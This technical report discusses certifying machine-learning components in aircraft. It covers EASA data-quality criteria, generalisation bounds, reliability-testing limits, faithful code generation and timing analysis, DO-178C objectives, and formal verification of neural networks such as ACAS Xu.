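A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to those in operation. These definitions come from slides that the MLEAP project (Machine Learning Application Approval) presented at EASA's AI Days in July 2024. The two-year, EU-funded project looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives.

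Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose snow partly hides one sign in 1,000. A representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten of these signs, too few to measure their miss rate usefully. If the developer adds 990 more, the set covers them much better, but they are about 90 times as common in the set as on the road. The developer must then measure their miss rate separately and weight it by one in 1,000 when estimating the overall rate.

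EASA suggests checking the completeness of data by dividing each operating parameter into intervals and counting the data points in each combination of intervals, or cell. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million cells, so 100,000 images leave at least 90% of them empty. Wider intervals would fill more of the cells but could hide gaps within them. The result therefore depends on an expert's judgement about how finely to divide each parameter.

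Standard statistical tests can check whether a dataset is representative in simple quantities such as brightness or time of day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. But two sets of images with the same distribution of brightness may still have very different backgrounds, and EASA accepts that it is impossible to codify every background. Developers can also use a separate function to estimate whether a dataset comes from the intended distribution. They check this function on data from inside and outside the domain, but they can only include the kinds of outside data they thought of.

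The MLEAP consortium found more than 80 methods for assessing data and chose about 20 to test. The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP* (2024) reports that the tested methods gave only indirect information about completeness and representativeness. The consortium had identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, and no method could isolate even a few of them. The consortium considered the methods useful for structuring an assessment if experts analyse the results.

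An uneven plot from principal component analysis is weak evidence that data are missing. The technique compresses data with many variables into a plot of two or three dimensions, which a complete and representative dataset is expected to fill evenly. In one trial, the consortium applied it to the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The tables are known to be complete, but their plot showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance between manoeuvres.

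The team enlarged the dataset of aircraft damage photographs with altered copies of existing images. The points on the plot became denser but covered a smaller area, which the team interpreted as better completeness and worse representativeness. The pattern of active neurons suggested that the model had learned nothing from the extra images. The team also hoped to assess air traffic control recordings by comparing numerical representations of speech, but none of the four representations it tried captured meaning, and it did not test the method on the recordings.

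The damage photographs also show the shortage of rare cases. One analysis used 3,659 images of dents for training but only 28 of lightning strikes, with six more lightning images for validation and three for testing. The project's target was more than 95% accuracy. If a model classifies all three test images correctly, the developer can be 95% confident only that its error rate on lightning strikes is below 63%. Confirming 95% accuracy with the same confidence would take at least 59 independent lightning images, all classified correctly.

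Automated tools can still save experts time. On a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the open-source tool Cleanlab flagged 120 labelling errors and 722 near-duplicates. The consortium concluded that the tool cannot replace human examination but can direct people to the images that most need it.

### A bound on generalisation

Even with good data, a network may make fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones. EASA asks applicants for a quantified limit on this difference, the generalisation gap. One such limit, which EASA gives as an example, comes from work that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971:

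G < √( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Here G is the gap between the error rate in training and the expected error rate in operation, N is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails because the sample was unlucky. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the family of models is, as the largest number of examples for which the family can reproduce every possible set of labels. For straight lines that divide points on a plane, d is 3, because a line can separate three points that form a triangle whatever their labels, but no set of four points allows this.

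Suppose δ is 0.05 and d equals the number of weights. This estimate of d is rough and fairly favourable, since d can be much higher in deep networks. For a small network with 50 weights and 100,000 training examples, d × ln(2N/d) is about 415 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

| | Small network: 50 weights | Large network: 10 million weights |
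|---|---|---|
| Limit with 100,000 examples | 6.5 percentage points | no useful limit |
| Limit with 100 million examples | 0.3 percentage points | 55 percentage points |
| Examples needed for a limit of 1 point | about 6 million | about 1.2 trillion |

With only 100,000 examples, the large network's family may be flexible enough to fit any labels, even random ones. Success in training then does not guarantee any level of performance on new images. A network of this size may still work well, because the formula allows for the worst model in the family and the worst possible distribution of data. EASA concludes that the limits for neural networks are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

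Other limits use different measures of complexity, such as the size of the weights. EASA's MLEAP summary warns that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who chose the network with the best score might get one that generalises worse.

Calculating the limit from a separate test set is more practical. The developer did not use these images to choose the weights, so the limit does not depend on the network's complexity. The disadvantage, as EASA notes, is that the applicant needs a large test set as well as a training set.

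### From missed images to missed signs

The acceptable miss rate depends on how the system uses the network's answers. DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software, but Pai assigns one to the network based on how often it will receive images that it gets wrong. The network's errors can then be included in the same fault analysis as hardware failures. The system's safety assessment allows missed signs in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

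The system collects twelve answers from the network and confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more images. If the network misses each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is the sum of the following term for every k from 7 to 12:

C(12,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

C(12,k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. When p is 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted probability. The total reaches the permitted probability when p is about 0.124. On these assumptions, a network that misses one image in ten can be used in a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

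Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 and uses half the distance to 0.124 as the tolerance for measurement error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the miss rate measured on n independent test images differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). A tolerance of 0.012 and a probability of 0.001 therefore require 26,393 images. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution, and a normal approximation for a miss rate near 10% would require only about 6,800 images.

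However, the frames are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers the 85 metres to the sign in about five and a half seconds. The pilot needs three seconds to react and the aircraft needs time to brake, which leaves little more than a second for all twelve images. The images are therefore nearly identical, and a network with fixed weights is likely to produce nearly the same output for each.

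Suppose one sign in 100 has glare that makes the network miss it in 90% of images, and the network misses other signs in about 9.2% of images. The overall miss rate is still 10%, so the network meets the per-image requirement. But the system misses almost every sign with glare, or about one sign in 100 overall. That is 50 times the permitted probability and 200 times what the formula predicts.

Pai argues that the formula can be used to set requirements but not to verify them, because real image sequences do not satisfy its assumptions. He also argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction. The glare example shows that the per-image requirement alone cannot guarantee this, so the applicant must also test the whole system on real sequences. Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs would take about 15,000 independent approaches without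 a miss.

Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic. It assumes stable conditions as well. If airports introduced a new sign design, the miss rate could rise without any change to the network.

### How far testing can go

As with conventional software, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r per hour requires about 3/r hours of testing without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total required rises to about 4.7/r hours.

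| Failure rate to demonstrate | Test time on one rig with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | about 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | about 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | about 340 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | about 340,000 years |

A hundred rigs could finish the test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in about four months. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only machine-learning constituents that contain no level A or B items. This restriction limits early projects to failure rates for which a statistical demonstration is at least conceivable.

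Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that other statistical methods do not avoid the problem at the strictest levels. Reliability growth models predict the future failure rate from the failures that engineers find and repair during testing, but reaching 10⁻⁹ this way would also take far too long. Another method is to have separate teams write versions of the same program. If two versions each failed once in 10⁵ hours, independently of each other, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10¹⁰ hours. But experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Measuring how rarely the versions fail together would take as much testing as measuring the final failure rate directly. Two neural networks trained on similar images have the same problem, since glare may cause both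 to fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how failure-free testing should change an assessor's beliefs about a system's failure rate. If the assessor starts with no strong opinion and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is roughly t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of 1,000 more is only about one half. An assessor who is confident of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after such a test must have been almost as confident beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good development practice, similar products and formal proof, and did not find it strong enough to justify that confidence.

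The usual reply is that DO-178C relies on a development process instead of a measured failure rate, and that its record is good. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that investigators have attributed no recorded commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under the standard. This excludes accidents in which software correctly carried out a dangerous requirement, as in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019. The record also provides little evidence that a trained network is safe, because the network's weights did not come from the DO-178C development process.

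Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, answer the statistical argument more directly by allowing for the possibility that a program has no faults. If an assessor is 90% sure of this before a successful test, the chance that the program will run without failure for ten times as long as the test is at least about 93%. Without that initial belief, the formula above gives only 9%. Their argument is reasonable for short, carefully verified code. It helps much less with a sign-recognition network whose requirement allows one missed image in ten, because nobody expects such a network to be free of errors.

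Simulation can provide the missing hours. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could complete 3 × 10⁹ hours in about four months. But a simulator can only show failures in conditions it reproduces, and a failure that occurs once in a billion hours may well involve something that nobody modelled. Simulated hours therefore do little to justify a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour unless the developer can show that the simulator includes the rare conditions that matter.

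Levy and Perl propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and that developers use a tool called RoMA to show that a network meets it. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates the probability of a failure from the curve. This lets it estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting failures. On small collision-avoidance networks, its results differed by less than 1% from exact calculations.

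The method relies on the curve being right where there are few or no data. Among 1,000 normally distributed scores, the highest is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean, while a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about six. RoMA tests whether the scores fit a normal distribution, but this cannot confirm the shape of the curve so far beyond the highest score. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption of normality does not hold for every kind of input. The developer also still has to show that the inputs selected for the test represent real operation.

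## Turning a trained model into code for the target computer

Most of the evidence for learning assurance comes from testing the trained model on a server, in a training framework such as Keras or PyTorch. The aircraft runs a different program, compiled for a much smaller processor. The measured miss rates apply to that program only if it behaves like the trained model, so the developer must either show that it does or repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer.

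### How the program comes to differ from the model

Some of the differences between the trained model and the code on the target computer are deliberate. Frameworks usually store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, but small processors often work faster with 8-bit integers, which have 256 possible values. Engineers call the conversion quantisation. If they map weights between −1 and 1 onto the integers from −127 to 127, a weight of 0.3172 becomes 40, which represents about 0.3150.

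Other differences come from the tools and the hardware. A compiler may merge a multiplication and the following addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. A code generator may merge whole layers, and a processor with parallel units may add a neuron's inputs in a different order. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) reports an experiment in which Wen and colleagues ran 87,840 models on five makes of chip. With no error message, 0.2% of the models gave a different output on an AMD chip than on an NVIDIA chip, and 14.1% did on an Apple chip. Rounding and reordering also affect avionics processors, though the experiment did not test any.

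The order of additions can be enough to change a decision. Suppose a stall-protection network adds contributions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and limits the elevator if the sum exceeds 0.6. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives two answers:

| Order of addition | Computed sum | Elevator limited? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | yes |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.6 | no |

The two orders round differently because these decimals have no exact binary form.

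A reversal like this can happen only when the score is very close to the threshold. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the program's score differs from the model's by at most ε, the decision changes for at most a fraction 2ε of inputs. This limit is one input in five million if ε is 10⁻⁷, and one in 25 if ε is 0.02. Careful 32-bit arithmetic therefore adds almost nothing to the error rate of a network that already misses one image in ten, but coarse quantisation can raise it substantially.

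### Exact and approximate preservation

A program exactly preserves a model's behaviour if it gives the same output, bit for bit, for every input. It approximately preserves the behaviour if its outputs may differ slightly but it still meets every performance requirement that the trained model met.

Preserving a model's semantics exactly takes a lot of work. The developer has to reproduce the framework's order of operations, its approximations of functions such as tanh, and the rounding of the hardware it runs on, and may have to redo this work when the framework changes. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for approximate preservation and tests it on two neural networks for helicopters.

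The first step is to write a description of the model that doesn't depend on the training software. It contains the operations, the weights and the flow of data between operations, but leaves out training details such as the loss function. The description can have four levels of detail, each of which includes the levels before it:

| Level | What the description specifies | A question it answers |
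|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mathematical formulas | What does each layer compute? |
| 1 | Number formats | What is 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers, which stop at 127? |
| 2 | Order of operations and approximations | Which inputs does a neuron add first? |
| 3 | Use of the hardware | Does the processor round once or twice? |

A program that matches the trained model at level 3 agrees with it exactly. At lower levels, the developer must allow for larger differences between the two.

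Valot and colleagues write the description in ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models. ONNX sometimes omits critical details of an operation and does not define what happens when a number goes out of range, so a working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-related use. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) extends another format, NNEF, so that engineers can also trace how a program divides work among parallel units.

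Next, a code generator turns the description into C. Valot and colleagues always had to adjust the exported ONNX file to suit the generator. None of the open-source generators they considered supported the main layer type in one of their networks, so they rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE. Each of these steps could introduce an error, so the method ends by comparing the program's outputs with the trained model's.

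### How much difference is acceptable

One of the networks, which estimates a helicopter's weight, had a mean absolute error of 0.053 on 4,288 test samples, against a limit of 0.07. If the program's output never differs from the model's by more than 0.017, its mean error cannot exceed that limit. Valot and colleagues calculate an allowance like this for each performance measure and apply the smallest to the program. For this network, the smallest allowance was 0.008, for R², which measures how much of the variation in the true values the model explains.

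| Arithmetic | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, generated C on an embedded PowerPC processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | no |

All the rows except the first come from tests on an Intel server.

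The allowance of 0.008 looks too large. The formula for R² uses the model's average signed error, 0.017, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In the worst case, the program would raise every overestimate and lower every underestimate, so nothing would cancel. The formula should then use the mean absolute error, 0.053, which reduces the allowance to about 0.003. The 32-bit program still passes by a factor of several thousand, but 16-bit floating point becomes borderline.

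The comparison uses only the outputs of the model and the program, so engineers can run it on far more inputs than they could practically label with correct answers. But the outputs may differ by more on inputs outside the sample. Valot and colleagues leave proving a limit on the difference for all inputs to future work.

### ACETONE generates C that engineers can trace

*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a code generator for trained feedforward networks, designed for traceability and predictable timing. The generator reads the model file and orders the layers so that each comes after those that supply its inputs. It then writes C code for each layer from a template and adds code to pass results between layers. An engineer can match each block of C to one layer in the model file. The generated program also reserves all its memory in advance.

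Engineers check the result by running the C program and the Keras model on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The examples in ONERA's public *ACETONE* code repository use 1,000 inputs for each of two networks. De Albuquerque Silva's *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* reports early tests that found no difference for a 64-bit network that used only simple arithmetic, and a difference of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for one that used tanh. Like any other code generator, ACETONE needs no tool qualification if engineers fully verify the code it generates.

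### Bounding the execution time

A flight controller fails if its answer arrives too late, even if the answer is correct, so engineers need to know the program's worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it can take on a given processor. Measurements give only the longest time observed. Static analysis tools such as OTAWA, which the ACETONE researchers use, instead examine the object code without running it. They determine which paths the program can take and how many times each loop can repeat, then use a model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on the time the slowest path can take.

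Neural networks suit this analysis because the size of each layer fixes the number of repetitions. A layer with 50 neurons and 100 inputs requires 5,000 multiplications, regardless of the input values. If each multiplication takes at most 12 cycles and each neuron adds at most 20 more, the layer takes at most 61,000 cycles, or 0.61 milliseconds at 100 MHz.

The processor causes more difficulty. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, analysed an image network based on GoogLeNet and obtained a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁰ cycles on one core, or 29 seconds at 1 GHz. They then divided the layers among four cores and added flags in shared memory so that each core waits for its input data. They calculated the new limit by adding up the layer times on each core and taking the slowest core's time wherever the cores had to wait for one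 another. The limit fell by only 8%, because two large layers that account for 83% of the time could not run in parallel.

These figures are not limits for the chip that ran the program, because OTAWA had no model of it and the researchers analysed code compiled for a different ARM processor instead. Cores that share memory also slow each other down, and the study allows for this with a margin instead of calculating it. On the real chip, one layer took unusually long in one of ten runs, which shows how easily a short series of measurements can miss a slow case. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) avoids some of this difficulty by converting networks trained in Keras into C for processors designed to have predictable timing.

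### An open accelerator with a simpler compiler

Larger networks may need an accelerator, hardware that performs many multiplications at once. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator is an open-source design for FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Its original compiler, TVM, makes so many transformations that they are hard to trace, and the TVM project has stopped supporting the accelerator.

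In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) describe a separate compiler they wrote. It pads each matrix with zeros to fit the hardware, cuts it into blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, and writes the blocks to a binary file. Engineers can inspect the result of each step.

The accelerator multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products as 32-bit integers. Each product is at most 16,384, so a neuron can add about 131,000 of them before the total can overflow. Within that limit, integer addition involves no rounding and gives the same total in any order. This makes it much easier to reproduce a quantised model's results exactly, although the developer still has to test how quantisation changed the original model.

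The researchers compiled LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and obtained bit-accurate results on two simulators. They still had to connect the layers by hand. The detailed simulation took 6,358 cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at 650 MHz, excluding the time to load and store data. This figure comes from one simulated run and is not a WCET limit, but the fixed sequence of instructions should make such a limit easier to calculate.

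### What DO-178C already covers

Conventional DO-178C objectives work well for this stage. The model description serves as the low-level requirements, and engineers can trace the inference code to it, review the loops, compare the outputs and analyse the timing. However, they cannot trace the weights in the description to the requirements above it.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) point out in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that this gap does not prevent compliance at DAL D. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so nobody has to trace individual weights. In their proposal, engineers train the network before the software process begins and supply it as a design model, with conventional written requirements above it. They then test the finished program against those requirements with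 normal and abnormal inputs.

They reject loading the weights as a separate data file, like a configuration table, because DO-178C would then require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. They consider this impossible for a large network.

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network that does not learn in service can meet every applicable level D objective. Their reading of the standard is convincing, but it depends on the fact that level D has few requirements for a program's internal design, so confidence that the network works must still come from the tests.

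### A runway-sign classifier aimed at DAL C

Level C requires traceable low-level requirements and statement coverage. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a system that detects and reads airport signs in camera images, to see how far a learned system could meet these objectives. The sign reader could warn the pilots, or brake automatically, if the aircraft were about to cross a holding position without permission.

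Two networks, developed by different people, examine each image. One is a YOLOv2 network written in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is a Faster R-CNN network written in Python and trained on images from the X-Plane simulator. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place, and otherwise marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network then needs to meet only DAL D for the whole system to meet DAL C.

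They examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D, including some from DO-331:

| Result | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | The network complies with the written requirements in tests |
| Tested on the model but not on the compiled code | 4 | The object code complies with the low-level requirements |
| Justified by the two networks and the monitor | 4 | The low-level requirements trace to the high-level requirements |
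| Not carried out | 1 | Tests cover how components exchange data and control one another |

The paper's total counts the last objective among those justified by the architecture, but its detailed entry says that conventional methods could meet the objective and that the study did not do this work. The study also excluded the objectives for developing and verifying source code, and did not install the networks on an aircraft computer.

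The architectural justification for the four objectives depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, but the study does not report how often they did. Using separate simulators, network designs and developers should make shared mistakes less likely. However, both datasets had to cover the same list of airports, weather conditions and distances, so a condition missing from that list could be missing from both. If both networks miss a sign, their outputs agree and the monitor does not catch the error.

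The monitor divides the area where the networks' two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts a result of 0.32 or more, so two boxes of equal size can pass when they share slightly less than half their area. The developers chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to limit wrong answers to a tolerable rate.

Traceability worked better for the data than for the weights. The developers tagged each image with the requirements it met, and a tool counted the images for each requirement. The resulting table includes 552 images, 48 of which show snow. Even if all 48 were independent test images and a network classified every one correctly, its error rate in simulated snow could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence.

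## Proving properties of neural networks

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For some networks, a program can instead prove that a statement about the network's behavior holds for every input in a region. Researchers developed much of this technique on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, which advises the drone when and how sharply to turn away from another aircraft.

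### From lookup tables to 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses seven numbers to describe an encounter: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of these values, an optimisation program scored five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

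The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers removed states where the scores vary smoothly, which made it 180 times smaller. The remaining 120 million states have five scores each, so at four bytes per score the table still needed 2.4 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimated in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that existing avionics could hold about 120 MB. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so they trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores.

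The compression loses information. A network trained with an ordinary loss function reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the two best scores are often close together. A loss function that penalised changes in the scores' ranking raised this to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network outperformed the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, probably because it smoothed out jumps between the table's points.

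A later version has 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers, and together they take up less than 3 MB.

### Stating a property and bounding the output

A property consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the output. For example, for every encounter in which the intruder is close and directly ahead, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A program called a verifier searches the region for an input whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, engineers can run this counterexample through the network and see the failure. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

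One method calculates bounds on each layer's outputs from the bounds on its inputs. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

p = max(0, a − b)

q = max(0, b − a)

The output is y = p + q, and the property requires y to be at most 1.5.

The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so p and q each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which does not prove the property. Yet the property is true, because y is the distance between a and b and cannot exceed 1. The bound is too loose because the interval calculation does not account for the fact that p and q cannot both be 1. The value of p reaches 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0, and q reaches 1 only when a is 0 and b is 1. If each of six layers doubled the width of the range, the final range would be 64 times too wide.

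Cutting the region into smaller pieces tightens the bound. If a is at most 0.5, then p is at most 0.5 and q at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same bound with p and q exchanged, which completes the proof.

Sloping lines can give a tighter bound in one pass. As a − b runs from −1 to 1, p stays on or below the straight line that rises from 0 to 1, so p ≤ (a − b + 1)/2. Similarly, q ≤ (b − a + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, a and b cancel, leaving y ≤ 1.

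| Method | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals over the whole region | 2 |
| Intervals after cutting the region in half | 1.5 |
| Intervals after cutting it into quarters | 1 |
| Sloping lines over the whole region | 1 |

### Searching the on and off states

The second method is exact. Each neuron is either on, when it passes its sum forward, or off, when it outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes every neuron's state, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. The tiny network has four combinations of states. With only p on, y is a − b, and with only q on, y is b − a, so y is at most 1 in both cases. With both on or both off, a must equal b and y is 0.

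An ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to avoid trying most of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. Their program, also called Reluplex, lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and then repairs the mismatch. It splits a neuron, trying its on and off states separately, only after repairing it five times. After the program had split about 10% of the neurons, bounds on the others often left them only one possible state.

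Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The first limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, taking 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead.

After 11 hours, Reluplex also found an input for which one network contradicted the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex returned a result. The researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. They may well be right, but in a certification project, somebody would have to justify dropping a requirement after the network had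 failed it.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

Research teams compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping-line bounds with repeated splitting. A new way of discarding parts of the search cut its running time by more than half on one type of control problem. α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026 against 12 other tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

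The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 combinations of network and property, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved them all, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of these tools, PyRAT, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network for the property that had taken Reluplex hours. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, including graphics processors. The totals also imply that one network sometimes advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, which Reluplex could not settle in time.

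These are the results of α,β-CROWN on networks of different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to resist small changes | not stated | 38 of 60 |
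| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain more kinds of non-linear operation, which are harder to bound. The size of the input region also affects difficulty. A case counts as solved even if the result is a counterexample, as it was in all 36 solved traffic-sign cases.

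### What DO-333 demands

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant meet verification objectives by mathematical analysis. A proof that covers every input to which a requirement applies can replace low-level tests of that requirement. The applicant must still test the program on its target computer, because a proof about a model cannot reveal problems such as a faulty sensor connection.

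The supplement requires a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and a justification for every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. It may fail to reach an answer, as the interval calculation did.

When proofs replace tests, there may be no test runs for measuring structural coverage. The applicant must instead show that the analysis fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code has no unintended data flows or extraneous parts. ACAS Xu's ten properties would not meet the completeness condition because they do not specify the correct advisory for most encounters. Proving them therefore adds to the evidence from testing but cannot replace it. Agogino and colleagues include formal checking of properties in the evidence they recommend for learned components, but do not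 specify how much each level of criticality requires.

A verifier's soundness is also harder to establish than that of the method it implements. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but both the verifier and the aircraft's computer round numbers. Reluplex monitored its rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never changed a result. A developer could deal with rounding on the aircraft by proving the property with a margin. For example, if "clear of conflict" always scores at least 0.01 worse than the best advisory, and the compiled program changes each score by at most 0.001, "clear of conflict" cannot become the best advisory. But the developer would have to prove that limit for all inputs, which Valot and colleagues had left to future work.

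Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, at least partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one such result and 3,164 accepted answers.

False proofs can be hard to detect. In one competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than another tool, α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's makers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof among those that remained.

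Like a prover for ordinary code, a verifier needs at most TQL-4, and at TQL-5 its behaviour in tests matters more than who wrote it. Researchers built Vibecheck in two months, mostly by having a language model write the code. It finished second in 2026 with no recorded errors. It would be safer for the verifier to output a proof that a small, qualified checker could then check, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

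### Small regions and missing definitions

Many proofs concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a sample. Katz and colleagues tested this around five input points for one ACAS Xu network. For one point, a change of at most 0.05 in the scaled inputs could change the advisory. For another, the advisory stayed the same for changes up to 0.1, but proving this took four hours.

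Even that second region is small. If each of the five inputs has a range of 1, a box extending 0.1 in each direction covers 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the domain. Covering the whole domain would take 3,125 such boxes, or 312.5 million if each extended only 0.01. For an image with thousands of pixels, this approach is infeasible. Robustness also does not guarantee a correct answer, since a network that misclassifies a sign may misclassify every slightly altered copy.

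Properties of ACAS Xu can cover large regions because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a network that takes camera images, an engineer might want to prove that it reports a runway whenever the image contains one. But nobody has a formula that determines this from the pixel values, so the verifier has no region to search. Engineers usually start from a labelled photograph instead and allow small changes to it. One competition benchmark for indoor robots allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 cases, but a real robot's camera moves much further.

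Another approach places an image-generating network in front of the network under test. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the inputs are then its distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine tools solved all 60 cases in this benchmark. The properties cover whole ranges of positions, but only for images that the generator can produce, so the proof does not cover a wet taxiway if the generator never produces one.

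### The network in the control loop

A collision-avoidance system must keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter, and a proof about single advisories may not ensure this. Suppose that, with an intruder directly ahead, the network used after a left-turn advisory advises right, and the one used after a right-turn advisory advises left. Both networks satisfy the rule against advising "clear of conflict". If the advisory changes every second and the aircraft turns at 3 degrees per second, its heading stays within 3 degrees of where it started, and it flies almost straight at the intruder. The designers included the previous advisory as an input to make successive advisories consistent, but none of the properties about individual networks guarantees this consistency.

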